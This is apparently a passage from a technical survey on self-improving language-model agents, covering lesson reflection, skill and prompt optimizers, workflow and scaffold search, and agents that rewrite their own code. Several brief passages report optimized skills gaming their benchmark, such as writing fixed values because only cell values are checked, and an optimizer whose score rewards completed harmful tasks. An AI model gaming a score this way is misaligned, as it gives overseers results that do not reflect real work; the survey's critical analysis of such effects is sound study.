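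When the 122B model revised the official skill, log-only and checked diagnoses produced skills that did about equally well on the held-out spreadsheet tasks, scoring 67.0% and 65.8%. But on questions about tables from Wikipedia, the log-only skill scored 39.8% and the checked one 76.3%, compared with 74.7% for the official skill before any revision. Tests on spreadsheets alone would not have revealed the log-only skill's drop. In one of the four set-ups that Ni and colleagues tried, log-only diagnosis did slightly better on average.

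ReasoningBank is the best evidence on the other side, since it improved without correct answers or human feedback. Its judge was right only 72.7% of the time on the shopping site. In a simulation that flipped some correct verdicts at random, the agent's success rate changed little as the judge's accuracy varied between 70% and 90%. But a real judge's mistakes are unlikely to be random. If it regularly accepts answers that merely look complete, the system will keep producing the same wrong lesson.

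Letta's experiment supports the same conclusion, though Letta was testing its own product. Letta Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.5, attempted the 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, wrote skills from its trajectories and attempted the tasks again. Skills written from the trajectories alone raised the score by 9 percentage points, and skills that also drew on the output of the benchmark's tests raised it by 15.7. Models almost never solved one of the tasks. The agent had been fixing errors as they appeared and had missed outdated references in some files, but with a skill it searched for all such references before building the program.

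Letta describes no held-out tasks, so the agent apparently used each skill on the task that had produced it. A skill could therefore contain most of the solution, as the note about desk 1 did. The experiment shows that written notes help with a second attempt at the same task and that better feedback makes better notes, but it gives little evidence about whether notes help with new tasks.

Neither result contradicts the objection as Huang and colleagues framed it. An agent on a website or a command line gets outside evidence all the time, because pages change and commands return errors. A model that reads such a trajectory afterwards has more evidence than one that is only told to think again. The invoice company's mistake in March was harder to learn from, because nothing contradicted the agent's report and the trajectory looked like a success. Without the accountant's correction, rereading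 the trajectory would not have produced the right lesson.

### Crediting the wrong lesson

A reliable verdict on an episode still doesn't show which part of it mattered. In reinforcement learning, working out which actions caused a result is called the credit assignment problem, and it applies to lessons too. After the failure with the mug, Reflexion's diagnosis was that the agent should have looked for the lamp before the mug. The diagnosis also included the lamp's location, desk 1. On the retry, the agent went straight to desk 1, took the mug first and then switched on the lamp. It succeeded without following the recommended order, so the location was probably what helped. A system that saved the diagnosis because the retry worked would keep a pointless rule about looking for the lamp first.

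Chance makes this worse. Suppose an agent solves a task 60% of the time. If it fails, writes a useless lesson and tries again, it will still succeed 60% of the time, and whenever it does, the lesson will appear to have worked. ExpeL's votes don't solve the problem, because GPT-4 votes for rules that look relevant to a trajectory without testing whether they affected the outcome.

Liu and colleagues describe a related problem, the reproduction gap, in which an agent solves a task once and writes a skill from that success, but another agent with the skill fails. Their system, reSolve, keeps only the skill folder from the original session, gives it to a new agent in a fresh copy of the task, and credits the skill only if that agent succeeds. This rules out successes that depended on something left over in the first session, but a skill can still pass by luck. reSolve tries up to 12 candidate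 skills per task and stops when one passes. If none of the skills helped and the agent had a 20% chance of solving the task on each try, the chance of at least one pass would still be 1 − 0.8¹², or 93%.

Repeating the test reduces the role of luck. With a useless lesson, the agent that succeeds 60% of the time would pass five runs in a row only 7.8% of the time. The runs should also include tasks the lesson wasn't meant for. When Ni and colleagues added edits to a skill one at a time, one edit fixed 57 failing tasks and broke 21 that had passed, and another fixed 26 and broke 46. They attribute most of the breakages to side effects unrelated to the fault the edit addressed, although some results would have changed anyway because the agent's behaviour varies between runs.

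## Optimizing prompts and skill documents against a score

An edit to a skill can fix some tasks and break others, so its value depends on the net effect, which an average score across many tasks can measure. A builder who trusts the score can have a program write many versions of a skill, test each one and keep the best, without first working out why it helps.

*GraphSkillEvo* (2026) states this as an optimization problem. An agent with a frozen model attempts each task x in a set D with the skill s in its context, and a scoring function gives the result r(x, s). The aim is to find the text s that maximizes the average score,

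J(s) = (1/|D|) Σ r(x, s).

The same formula works for a prompt. For the invoice company, D could be the 200 settled invoices and r could be 1 for a correct reconciliation and 0 for a wrong one, so J would be the share the agent gets right. The builder divides the tasks into a training set that supplies trajectories to learn from, a validation set for choosing between versions, and a test set for measuring the final choice.

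### Searching without gradients

A model's weights are numbers, so ordinary training can calculate a gradient, which gives the effect on the error of a tiny change in each weight, and then adjust all the weights slightly to reduce the error. Text can't be adjusted this way because there is nothing halfway between "subtract" and "ignore", and a new word may reverse the agent's behaviour or make no difference. The score also depends on tools and files that a gradient can't be calculated through, and a company that rents a model usually can't see its weights. A text optimizer therefore has to propose a new version of the text, run the agent with it and compare the scores.

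OPRO, from 2023, gives a language model a list of earlier prompts with their scores and has it write a better one. The scores show which prompts worked but not why. For example, if most of an invoice prompt's failures involve credit notes, a score of 71% doesn't reveal that pattern.

DSPy, also from 2023, is a programming framework for systems that call a model several times. A developer declares what each call takes in and returns, and an optimizer fills in the prompts. One optimizer, MIPRO, searches for a good combination of instructions and worked examples. The program's structure stays fixed, but the next section covers systems that change it too.

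TextGrad replaces the gradient with written criticism. A model criticizes the final output, and the system passes the criticism back through the earlier steps so that each prompt gets its own suggestions.

### GEPA: keeping prompts that are good at different things

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, combined written feedback with an evolutionary search. GEPA keeps a pool of candidates, each a full set of prompts for the system. The pool starts with the developer's original prompts, and GEPA repeats these steps until it has used up its budget:

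1. Pick a candidate from the pool, and one of its prompts to improve.
2. Run the candidate on a small batch of training tasks, and collect the trajectories, scores and any written feedback, such as a compiler's error messages.
3. Have a language model read this material, work out what the prompt got wrong and write a new version.
4. Run the new version on the same batch. If the average score hasn't improved, discard it.
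5. Otherwise, add it to the pool and score it on every validation task.

At the end, GEPA returns the candidate with the highest average validation score. In one experiment, a system had to search twice to answer a question, and it started with a one-line prompt to write the second query. GEPA rewrote the prompt with instructions to look for what the first search had missed. For example, if the first result gave the population of a small parish but the question was about the whole region, the model should search for the region.

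Always picking the candidate with the best average score in step 1 can discard other useful candidates. The invented scores below are for three invoice prompts on four tasks.

| Prompt | Credit note | Foreign currency | Split payment | Duplicate invoice | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.55 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.60 |

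A search that keeps only the prompt with the best average would keep A, and one that keeps the best two would keep A and C. Both would drop B, the only prompt that handles split payments. GEPA keeps every prompt that is best on at least one task, unless another prompt is at least as good on every task and better on some. It therefore keeps A and B and drops C, which is worse than A on every task. It then picks prompts in proportion to the number of tasks each one leads, so it picks A three quarters of the time and B one quarter. A later rewrite of B could add the missing rules for credit notes and currencies. If the rewrite matched A on the other three tasks and kept B's score on split payments, its average would be 0.875.

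Agrawal and colleagues tested this selection rule separately on four benchmarks with Qwen3 8B, a small open model. GEPA raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always improving the best candidate and 5.1 for keeping the top four by average.

The GEPA paper also compares GEPA with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that changes the model's weights. GRPO used 24,000 rollouts, or scored episodes, for each benchmark.

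| Benchmark | Start | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several articles) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| HoVer (checking claims) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (protecting private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
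| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

The paper's headline claim that GEPA uses up to 35 times fewer rollouts than GRPO counts only the 678 rollouts GEPA needed to find its best IFBench prompt, not the 3,593 it used in total. Over the full runs, GEPA used about a sixth as many rollouts as GRPO on average, and most of GEPA's were for validation. Agrawal and colleagues mention that recent GRPO studies use up to hundreds of thousands of rollouts. Their results are therefore good evidence that GEPA learns more from a small rollout budget, but they don't establish which method would do better with a large one.

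GEPA also did better than other prompt optimizers. It raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score on six benchmarks from 53.0 to 65.2, compared with 59.1 for TextGrad and 58.7 for MIPROv2, the current version of MIPRO. Its prompts were up to 9.2 times shorter than MIPROv2's, which contain worked examples. Prompts that GEPA had written for Qwen3 8B, used unchanged, raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average to 62.0.

### SkillOpt: small edits with a validation test

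GEPA can rewrite any amount of a prompt at once, but *SkillOpt* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) limits its optimizer to a few edits at a time in a single skill document. One model does the tasks, and a separate one makes the edits.

By default, the agent attempts 40 training tasks with the current skill. The optimizer model reads the failures and successes in separate groups of up to eight and suggests text to add, delete or replace. It merges and ranks the suggestions, then applies at most four, a limit that falls to two as training goes on. Yang and colleagues call this limit a textual learning rate, after the setting that controls how far each training step moves a model's weights. The limit also makes a rewrite less likely to erase useful detail, a problem that ACE, covered in a later section, addresses too.

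The agent then attempts the validation tasks with the edited skill, and SkillOpt keeps the new version only if its score is strictly higher. If the edits are rejected, the optimizer receives a record of them and any drop in score, so it can avoid repeating them. After each of four passes through the training tasks, SkillOpt also runs the same 20 tasks with the skill from the previous pass and the current one. The optimizer uses the differences in the results to write longer-term advice in a part of the document that ordinary edits can't change. This advice must also pass the validation test.

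Yang and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks, and also ran GPT-5.5 on five of the benchmarks inside two coding agents, Codex and Claude Code. SkillOpt had or tied for the best score in all 52 combinations. The table gives GPT-5.5's scores without a coding agent.

| Benchmark | No skill | Expert-written skill | GEPA | SkillOpt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SearchQA (questions with search results) | 77.7 | 81.8 | 84.8 | 87.3 |
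| SpreadsheetBench | 41.8 | 72.9 | 73.6 | 80.7 |
| OfficeQA (questions about office documents) | 33.1 | 66.9 | 63.9 | 72.1 |
| DocVQA (questions about scanned documents) | 78.8 | 90.1 | 89.1 | 91.2 |
| LiveMath (mathematics) | 37.6 | 38.4 | 43.2 | 66.9 |
| ALFWorld | 83.6 | 91.8 | 85.8 | 95.5 |

SkillOpt raised the average score from 58.8 to 82.3. Expert-written skills averaged 73.7, so much of that gain was available without an optimizer. Across all seven models, SkillOpt's average gain over no skill was 17.6 points. Using a frontier model as the optimizer helped, but in four tests, a smaller model editing its own skill achieved 56% to 74% of the gain produced with GPT-5.5 as the optimizer.

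The final skills had between 379 and 1,995 tokens, and each contained only one to four accepted updates. A single update accounted for the whole LiveMath gain. One rule in that skill is to rank the options by strength when a multiple-choice question asks for the strongest true statement. This is useful for the benchmark, but it's closer to exam technique than to mathematics.

The ablations, which remove one part of the method at a time, give mixed support for the design. Removing both the end-of-pass advice and the optimizer's own notes on past edits lowered the SpreadsheetBench score from 77.5 to 55.0. Other effects were smaller. On LiveMath, removing the limit on edits lowered the score by 4.0 points, and removing the record of failed edits lowered it by 2.4. Differences of this size could be noise, because two LiveMath results that both appear to use the default settings are 61.3 and 56.5.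 Yang and colleagues credit the validation test with preventing harmful edits, but none of the main ablations removes it.

The skills also raised scores when transferred to other agents, models and benchmarks, but the gains varied widely. A spreadsheet skill trained in Codex raised the score in Claude Code from 22.1 to 81.8, slightly above the 80.4 from training there directly. A LiveMath skill transferred the same way added only 1.6 points. A spreadsheet skill trained for GPT-5.4 added 9.4 points on the smaller GPT-5.4-mini, compared with 11.4 from training for that model directly. On GPT-5.4-nano, the smallest version, it added only 3.0 points, compared with 19.0 from direct training. A skill trained on one mathematics benchmark added between 1.3 and 3.7 points on another.

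*GraphSkillAA* (2026) points out that methods that accept or reject a whole version make it hard to test or reverse individual parts of a skill. A version with three good edits and one bad one can pass the validation test, so the bad edit is kept.

### SkillGrad: written gradients without a validation test

*SkillGrad* (Wang, Lan and colleagues, 2026) follows ordinary training more closely. After each batch of four tasks, a model diagnoses the failures, and also the successes on tasks that the original skill failed, to identify what improved. These diagnoses serve as the gradient. Another model records recurring problems and whether the skill already covers them. This record acts as momentum, which steadies ordinary training by carrying over the direction of earlier steps. A final model then edits the skill folder, putting general advice in SKILL.md and rare cases in supporting files.

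Unlike SkillOpt, SkillGrad keeps every edit and doesn't use a validation set, which saves money. A run of ten updates with GPT-5.4 cost about $6.40. On 120 held-out spreadsheet tasks, GPT-5.4 scored 62.5% without a skill, 55.8% with a skill that a model wrote in a single attempt, and 71.1% after SkillGrad improved that skill. Starting from the same skill, Trace2Skill reached 65.3%. Wang and colleagues did not compare SkillGrad with SkillOpt or GEPA.

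In one SkillGrad run, the score rose from 63.3% after the first update to 72.5% after the tenth, then fell to 70.0% after the thirteenth. The fall amounts to three tasks out of 120, so it may be noise, but SkillGrad has no way to detect or reverse a real decline.

### Does a strong model still need a prescribed procedure?

GEPA and SkillOpt both fix the order of work in advance. *Rethinking Self-Evolving Agents* (Xue and Yang, 2026) tests whether a strong model does better when it plans the work itself. In the paper's method, Open-Ended Optimization (OEO), the optimizer model decides when to inspect the evidence, run the agent on chosen tasks, rewrite the skill, return to an earlier version, or stop. The surrounding software still sets the goal and the budget and withholds the final test.

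With GPT-5.5 as the optimizer, OEO won 12 of 14 comparisons with SkillOpt and GEPA, tied one and lost one by 0.21 points. On practice tasks, the agent typically used about a third of SkillOpt's token allowance. But in four of the eight settings, the optimizer model used about as many tokens as SkillOpt's allowance, or slightly more.

OEO raised GPT-5.5's LiveMath score from 38.7% to 68.5%. When GPT-5.5 instead rewrote the skill once without seeing any results, the score fell to 34.7%, so the gain from OEO did not come only from what the model already knew.

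Each score comes from a single run, and some of the wins are narrow. On OfficeQA with GPT-5.5, OEO beat SkillOpt by four questions out of 172. OEO's largest lead over SkillOpt was 18.5 points on LiveMath, where SkillOpt scored 50.0%. Yang and colleagues had reported 66.9% for SkillOpt with the same model, which would reduce OEO's lead to less than two points, though the two set-ups may differ.

Xue and Yang's test with weaker optimizers is the clearest argument for keeping a procedure. The optimizers all edited skills for the small model Qwen3.5-4B, which started at 30.6% on LiveMath and 66.9% on SearchQA.

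| Optimizer | LiveMath, OEO | LiveMath, SkillOpt | SearchQA, OEO | SearchQA, SkillOpt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | No valid action | 55.6 | No valid action | 65.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 49.2 | 58.9 | 68.1 | 71.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 65.3 | 61.3 | 75.1 | 72.2 |

The middle model did better with SkillOpt's fixed steps, and the smallest couldn't use OEO at all. The comparison slightly favours SkillOpt, which kept its full budget, while OEO with the weaker models could use only as many tokens as GPT-5.5 had needed. Even so, a company that runs a small model on its own machines has good reason to use a fixed procedure. A company with access to a frontier model could start with an open-ended procedure, as long as the model can't change the score, see the final test or exceed the budget.

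### What an optimizer needs

In its summary of SkillOpt, Microsoft recommends the method where there is automatic evaluation or a reliable verifier. An optimizer selects for whatever the score rewards. When Agrawal and colleagues set GEPA to look for prompts that lowered the score, it added irrelevant facts about honey and dolphins to the prompt, and GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on AIME-2025 fell from 76% to 10%. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) describes a version of SkillOpt whose score counts a completed harmful task as a success, so an edit that makes the agent better at harmful work can pass the validation test.

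SkillOpt's spreadsheet skill instructs the agent to write fixed values even when the request mentions formulas, because the benchmark checks only the values in the cells. An accountant who wanted a total that updates itself would consider that an error. An average score can also hide an important loss. For example, a new version might make fewer currency errors but miss more duplicate payments. *Branch2Skill* (2026) guards against this by rejecting a new version if any of several chosen measures falls.

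The optimizer needs many, varied tasks. SkillOpt reached 47.5% on SpreadsheetBench with one training example, 69.0% with a fifth of the training set, and 78.0% with all of it. If all 200 invoices came from the paper supplier, the optimizer could raise the score with rules that suit only that supplier, and validation invoices from the same supplier wouldn't reveal the problem.

Repeated runs take up much of the budget. Suppose the invoice company uses 80 invoices for training, 40 for validation and 80 for the final test. Four passes through the training set take 320 episodes, and validating eight versions takes another 320. Running the old and new skills five times each on the test set takes 800 more, for a total of 1,440, not counting SkillOpt's end-of-pass comparisons. With 40 validation invoices, one extra success is enough for a new version to pass, and that could easily be luck. A later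 section covers the statistics of choosing a winner this way.

Those final runs are worth doing. *Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?* (2026) compared nine optimized skills with their starting versions, using DeepSeek models. For seven of the nine, the change in success rate was smaller than the difference between repeated runs of the starting skill. All nine made the agent read 1.08 to 1.43 times as much text, mainly because episodes took more turns.

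The optimizers in that study also shortened the skill in only one of 59 edits. Removal may deserve more attention. In *SkillMOO* (2026), which optimizes bundles of skills for software engineering, dropping a skill raised the pass rate in 13 of 16 cases, while adding one raised it in none of nine. These counts are small, but an optimizer can test a deletion as easily as an addition, and a shorter skill is easier for a person to check.

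## Searching over workflows and agent designs

A prompt optimizer changes only the text a model reads, but some faults lie in the program around the model. If the invoice agent often misreads totals, having it read each invoice three times and take the majority answer may help more than better wording. A builder can automate the search for such designs by using a separate designer, usually a strong model, to write new scaffolds for the working agent and test them. The working agent's model and the designer's own code stay fixed.

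### What a design contains

*AFlow* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) describes a workflow as a set of nodes joined by edges. Each node is a model call with its own model, prompt, output format and temperature (which controls randomness). The edges determine which call runs next and what information it gets. A simple graph handles loops and conditions poorly, so AFlow writes the edges as Python code. Code can also include tools, memory and several models with different roles.

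The number of possible designs grows quickly with the number of steps. AFlow offers seven ready-made operations, such as reviewing an answer, voting between answers and running a program. Choosing one for each of five steps gives 7⁵ = 16,807 workflows even with fixed prompts, so the designer has to choose which few to test.

### Meta Agent Search

Hu, Lu and Clune (2024), in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, had GPT-4 design agents for the cheaper GPT-3.5 to run. Their method, Meta Agent Search, starts with an archive of known designs, such as one in which several copies of a model debate an answer. GPT-4 reads the archive, describes a new idea, writes it as a Python function and reviews it twice for novelty. GPT-3.5 then runs the new agent on validation questions, and GPT-4 can try up to five times to fix any errors. The archive keeps the design and its score, even if the score is poor,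 and the cycle repeats 25 or 30 times. On ARC, a set of visual puzzles, the best agent combined feedback methods from three earlier designs that had not scored well.

The table gives scores on held-out questions. The prompt optimizer is OPRO, from the previous section.

| Test | Best hand-designed agent | Prompt optimizer | Meta Agent Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 65.8 | 69.1 | 79.4 |
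| Mathematics | 39.0 | 30.6 | 53.4 |
| Mixed subjects | 65.9 | 67.6 | 69.6 |
| Graduate-level science | 31.6 | 32.9 | 34.6 |

The gains on mixed subjects and science are within the margin of error. The best mathematics agent scored 69.5% on a new set of school mathematics problems, compared with 43.6% for the best hand-designed agent. On mixed subjects, the three agents transferred from mathematics scored between 62.4% and 67.0%, which is not clearly better than the 65.9% scored by a hand-designed agent.

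Meta Agent Search did less well in a later test by Zhang and colleagues, who ran it for 30 rounds with GPT-4o-mini as the working model. The resulting agents averaged 67.2 on six benchmarks, while a single plain call to the same model averaged 72.8. They blame the growing archive for filling the designer's prompt with irrelevant detail, though they were testing a competitor to their own method.

### One round of AFlow

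AFlow searches a tree of designs, where each node is a complete workflow and each branch is an edit. It sets aside 20% of the problems for validation, keeps those whose scores vary most between runs, and runs for up to 20 rounds. In a published log from competition mathematics, the blank template scored 48.7% on validation. Adding a step that writes and runs Python raised this to 52.4%, and adding a vote between several solutions raised it to 52.8%.

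The next round starts by selecting a workflow to edit. The chance of picking workflow i is

P(i) = λ/n + (1 − λ) · exp(α(sᵢ − s_max)) / Σ exp(α(sⱼ − s_max)),

where n is the number of candidates, s is a score and s_max is the highest score. The first term gives every candidate an equal chance, and the second favours high scores. The candidates are the top few workflows and the blank template. With λ = 0.2, α = 0.4 and scores in percentage points, the three workflows have chances of 14%, 40% and 45%. The paper's appendix swaps the values of λ and α, which would make the chances 25%, 37% and 39%.

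In round 5 of the log, AFlow picked the third workflow. The designer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, read the workflow's code, the results of earlier edits to it, and examples of its wrong answers. It made one change, adding a call that writes a detailed solution and having the voting step compare this solution with the others. The new workflow averaged 55.1% over five runs on the validation problems. AFlow recorded the edit as a success for the workflow it came from, so the designer would see it if AFlow picked that workflow again. *FlowScout* (2026) uses a more standard tree search, which passes each score back up the branch and keeps an average for every workflow on it.

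The log also shows how uncertain these scores are. Another AFlow edit to the same workflow had the same description but scored 53.8%. An edit with almost the same description scored 50.4%. The code may have differed, but a builder who saw only the 55.1% score would overestimate how much the idea helped.

On held-out problems, AFlow's workflows averaged 80.3 across the six benchmarks. The best simple method, which takes a majority vote of five answers, averaged 76.0. The paper's abstract reports this 4.3-point difference as a relative gain of 5.7%.

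### Searching whole scaffolds

AFlow's designer gets short records of past attempts, while the designer in *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) can search folders holding the code, scores and full trajectories of every earlier scaffold. This designer is Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6. One evaluation can produce 10 million tokens of logs, far more than fits in a context window, so the designer chooses which files to open. In the most demanding experiment, it read a median of 82 files per round. It can then rewrite any part of the scaffold, including how the agent retrieves information and manages memory.

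The designer found a much better scaffold when it had access to the trajectories. On a text-classification task, the best scaffold scored 41.3% on the search tasks when the designer had only code and scores, and 38.7% when it also had written summaries. With the trajectories, the best score was 56.7%. The summaries probably left out the details that explained the failures.

The chosen scaffold scored 48.6% on held-out examples, compared with 40.9% for ACE, a method for maintaining an agent's notes. It also used less than a quarter as much context as ACE. Most of the gain in score came from one of the three datasets, which covers criminal charges. On nine new datasets, the scaffold averaged 73.1%, compared with 70.2% for ACE.

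A second search designed a method for retrieving solved problems to use as examples in olympiad mathematics. The resulting scaffold raised the average score on 200 new problems by 4.7 points across five models, four of which had played no part in the search. However, a standard method that retrieves the five most similar problems gained 4.0 points without any search. On the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a new scaffold passed 76.4% with Opus 4.6, up from 74.7% for the best scaffold the search started from. Lee and colleagues searched and tested on the same 89 tasks, so this result isn't evidence of how the scaffold would perform on new ones.

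In *HarnessBank*, Luo, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested their scaffolds on separate tasks. Their designer, Claude Opus 4.8, reads the trajectories of a smaller model, Qwen3.6-27B, and identifies recurring failures. HarnessBank files each successful scaffold by the part it changes and the failure it addresses, and keeps the best one in each category. The designer can invent a new fix or combine fixes from different categories.

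HarnessBank first runs a new scaffold on a sample of training tasks. It then checks that the test ran properly, that the new code was actually used, and that the gain is larger than chance would explain. For the last check, it divides the average gain per task by its standard error and requires a result of at least 1.96. For example, an average gain of 10 points over 40 tasks, with a standard deviation of 30, gives 10 / (30/√40) = 2.1 and passes. In one experiment, removing this check didn't change the final score, but the search accepted two useless scaffolds and ran until it hit its limit.

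The last column of this table gives the share of held-out tasks that the original scaffold solved at least once in three attempts.

| Benchmark | Original scaffold, one attempt | HarnessBank, one attempt | Original scaffold, any of three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 36.1 | 45.4 | 52.8 |
| LiveCode (programming) | 58.1 | 71.8 | 66.7 |
| Omni-MATH | 54.3 | 66.0 | 65.0 |
| BrowseComp+ (web research) | 16.9 | 30.8 | 33.8 |
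| GDPval (office work) | 43.7 | 52.9 | 58.6 |
| AppWorld | 41.3 | 56.7 | 67.3 |
| SWE-bench (software faults) | 47.4 | 52.6 | 61.5 |

All the gains except the one on SWE-bench, which had only 26 test tasks, passed the same statistical check.

### Is it the design or the extra computation?

A workflow that makes six model calls should be compared with other ways of using six calls. Hu and colleagues scored their agents on performance alone, and their designs often generate several answers, refine them and vote, so the extra calls could account for much of the gain.

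AFlow's cost figures are better evidence for design. The table covers one pass through its held-out HumanEval programming problems.

| Method | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, plain call | 87.0 | $0.02 |
| GPT-4o-mini, vote of five answers | 91.6 | $0.18 |
| GPT-4o-mini, AFlow workflow | 94.7 | $0.05 |
| GPT-4o, plain call | 93.9 | $0.64 |
| GPT-4o, AFlow workflow | 96.2 | $1.01 |

The AFlow workflow did better than the vote at less than a third of the cost, so extra calls can't explain its advantage there. Its advantage on MBPP, another programming benchmark, may partly come from extra information. The winning workflow runs each program on one of the problem's test cases and repairs the program if it fails, which a simple vote doesn't do, though a hand-written loop could.

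On five of HarnessBank's seven benchmarks, the original scaffold solved more tasks in three attempts than the evolved one solved in a single attempt. A builder who can reliably recognise a correct answer and afford three attempts might therefore do better by retrying with the original. Without a reliable way to check answers, the evolved scaffold is more useful. On LiveCode, Qwen often used its whole reasoning allowance and returned nothing. The evolved scaffold's main fix was to switch off extended reasoning only after that happened. Raising the allowance sixteenfold didn't produce the same gain, so the fix did more than add computation.

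Search methods should also be compared with independent attempts that don't learn from earlier results. Lee and colleagues gave several methods the same number of scaffold evaluations on the text-classification task. The best independent attempt scored 44.2% on the search tasks, above GEPA (40.2%) and an evolutionary program search called OpenEvolve (43.3%), and close to TTT-Discover (45.6%). Only Meta-Harness, at 56.7%, was clearly better. However, its designer read far more text, so it used more tokens for the same number of evaluations.

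Luo and colleagues compared HarnessBank with GEPA and the Darwin Gödel Machine (a coding agent covered in the next section), giving each a roughly similar number of episodes. HarnessBank had significant gains on four of five benchmarks, the Darwin Gödel Machine on one and GEPA on none. But HarnessBank used Opus 4.8 to design its changes, while the other two used the 27-billion-weight Qwen model. A stronger optimizer can make a large difference, as Xue and Yang found with skill documents, so this comparison doesn't show which search method is better.

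### What happens when the model changes

A new model can make a complicated design unnecessary, as happened with Anthropic's context resets. Hu and colleagues' best ARC agent for GPT-3.5 relied on elaborate feedback. With the stronger Claude Sonnet, it scored 38.7%, slightly below a simple hand-designed agent that revises its own answer (39.3%). Another of their agents, with simpler feedback and more rounds of revision, scored 48.3%. AFlow's HumanEval workflow raised GPT-4o-mini's score by 7.7 points but GPT-4o's by only 2.3, since GPT-4o had less room to improve.

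A scaffold can also help one model and harm another of similar strength. HarnessBank's fix for excessive reasoning in Qwen3.6-27B raised its Omni-MATH score by 11.7 points and a larger Qwen model's by 11.0. Gemini 3 Flash, which reasoned too little, lost 1.5 points with that fix and gained 15.3 with one that increased its reasoning. When Luo and colleagues added the fix that helped Gemini to the larger Qwen model's scaffold, the score fell by 15.7 points. *The Harness Is the Model* (Huyut, 2026) found a similar pattern with four models in five scaffolds on 156 simulated banking cases. Averaged over the models, the scaffolds' rates of correct handling differed by less than five points, but for one model the best and worst scaffolds were 11.5 points apart.

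Lee and colleagues are more optimistic and expect the strategies their search finds to work with stronger future models. Their mathematics scaffold did help all four models not used in the search, but only slightly more than standard retrieval did. Builders should therefore retest a scaffold after each change of model, and may need to repeat the search. A Meta-Harness search takes a few hours, so repeating it is practical for builders who can afford the model calls.

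### When to search and when to write a simple loop

A search, like a self-made tool, has to pay for itself. If the invoice company tested 20 workflows five times each on 40 validation invoices, it would run 4,000 episodes, each of which could involve several model calls. *Designing Domain-Specific Agents via Hierarchical Task Abstraction Mechanism* (2025) reports that one 20-round AFlow search cost about $44. On HumanEval, running AFlow's workflow with GPT-4o-mini instead of calling GPT-4o directly saves about $0.59 per pass through roughly 131 problems. At that rate, a $44 search would pay for itself after about 9,800 problems, though this is only a rough estimate because the search cost and the saving come from different tasks.

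Like prompt optimization, search needs a reliable score and a supply of test tasks. *HarnessBank*'s SWE-bench result shows that 26 test tasks can be too few to confirm a gain of five points. Search makes most sense when the task is frequent, the model will stay in use for some time, and better wording hasn't fixed the failures.

For most other jobs, a hand-written loop is a better starting point. It costs little, a programmer can read all of it, and it is easy to change when a new model arrives. It can also perform well. Zhou and colleagues point to Agentless, which repairs software in three fixed steps (find the fault, write a fix, test it) and gets results competitive with more elaborate agents.

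The invoice company could begin with one model, its search and calculation tools, and a check that the final figures add up. Reading 50 failed trajectories might reveal one common fault that a programmer can fix in an afternoon. If failures remain, the company should measure how much a stronger model or a second attempt helps for the same money before it pays for a search. It should be ready to keep its original loop if no new scaffold scores higher, as *HERO* (2026) does in its own runs of Meta-Harness.

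## Coding agents that rewrite their own code

In Meta Agent Search and similar methods, a designer writes new agents but never gets better at designing them. A coding agent can be its own designer, because its scaffold is a folder of code and its job is to edit code. If it edits that folder well, the next version may be better at both repairing software and editing its own scaffold.

### From proofs to tests

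The strictest version of this idea is Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which must prove that a rewrite will help before making it. As *Goedel Machines* describes it, the machine starts with axioms about its own code, its environment and its utility, which is the total reward it expects to collect. It then looks for a proof that making a particular rewrite now has higher expected utility than continuing to search. Since continuing to search includes the chance of finding something better, Schmidhuber showed that every accepted rewrite is globally optimal. The guarantee covers only what the axioms can prove, and Kurt Gödel, the logician the machine is named after, showed that any such system leaves some true statements unprovable.

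Nobody can write such a proof for a practical agent that runs on a language model. Zhang, Hu and colleagues point out in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) that a tool that runs tests might help one coding agent and confuse another, depending on the model's training and the task. Practical systems therefore run the changed agent on sample tasks and compare scores, which gives much weaker evidence than a proof. If an agent solves half of 60 tasks, the standard error of its score is about 6.5 percentage points, so a real gain of five points can look like a loss.

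STOP, the Self-Taught Optimizer, was an early example. It starts with a short program that uses a language model to improve other programs, then applies that program to itself. It scores each version by the quality of the programs that version produces. SICA, the Self-Improving Coding Agent (2025), edits its whole codebase. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that in each round, SICA tests the agent on benchmarks and chooses the best version so far to edit the code. Sub-agents then propose and write a change, and a separate step checks it. Darzi, Balija and He report in *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) that SICA's score on a random subset of SWE-bench Verified rose from 17% to 53%.

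### The Darwin Gödel Machine

SICA always builds on its best version, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) keeps an archive of versions and can build on any of them. It starts with one simple agent that has a command line and an editor. The editor can only view or overwrite whole files. The DGM repeats these steps:

1. Choose a parent from the archive.
2. Give a separate model, OpenAI's o1, the log of a task the parent failed. The model proposes one general improvement, written like a request to a software engineer.
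3. Have the parent make the change in a copy of its own code.
4. Test the new agent on 10 tasks. If it can still edit code, test it on 50 more. On SWE-bench, the most promising agents attempt 200 in total.
5. Add the new agent to the archive if it runs and can edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

Unlike Live-SWE-agent, which writes tools in the middle of a task, the DGM makes its changes between rounds of testing.

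The choice of parent favours agents with high scores and few children. If an agent solves a share α of its tasks and has n children that can edit code, its weight is

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n).

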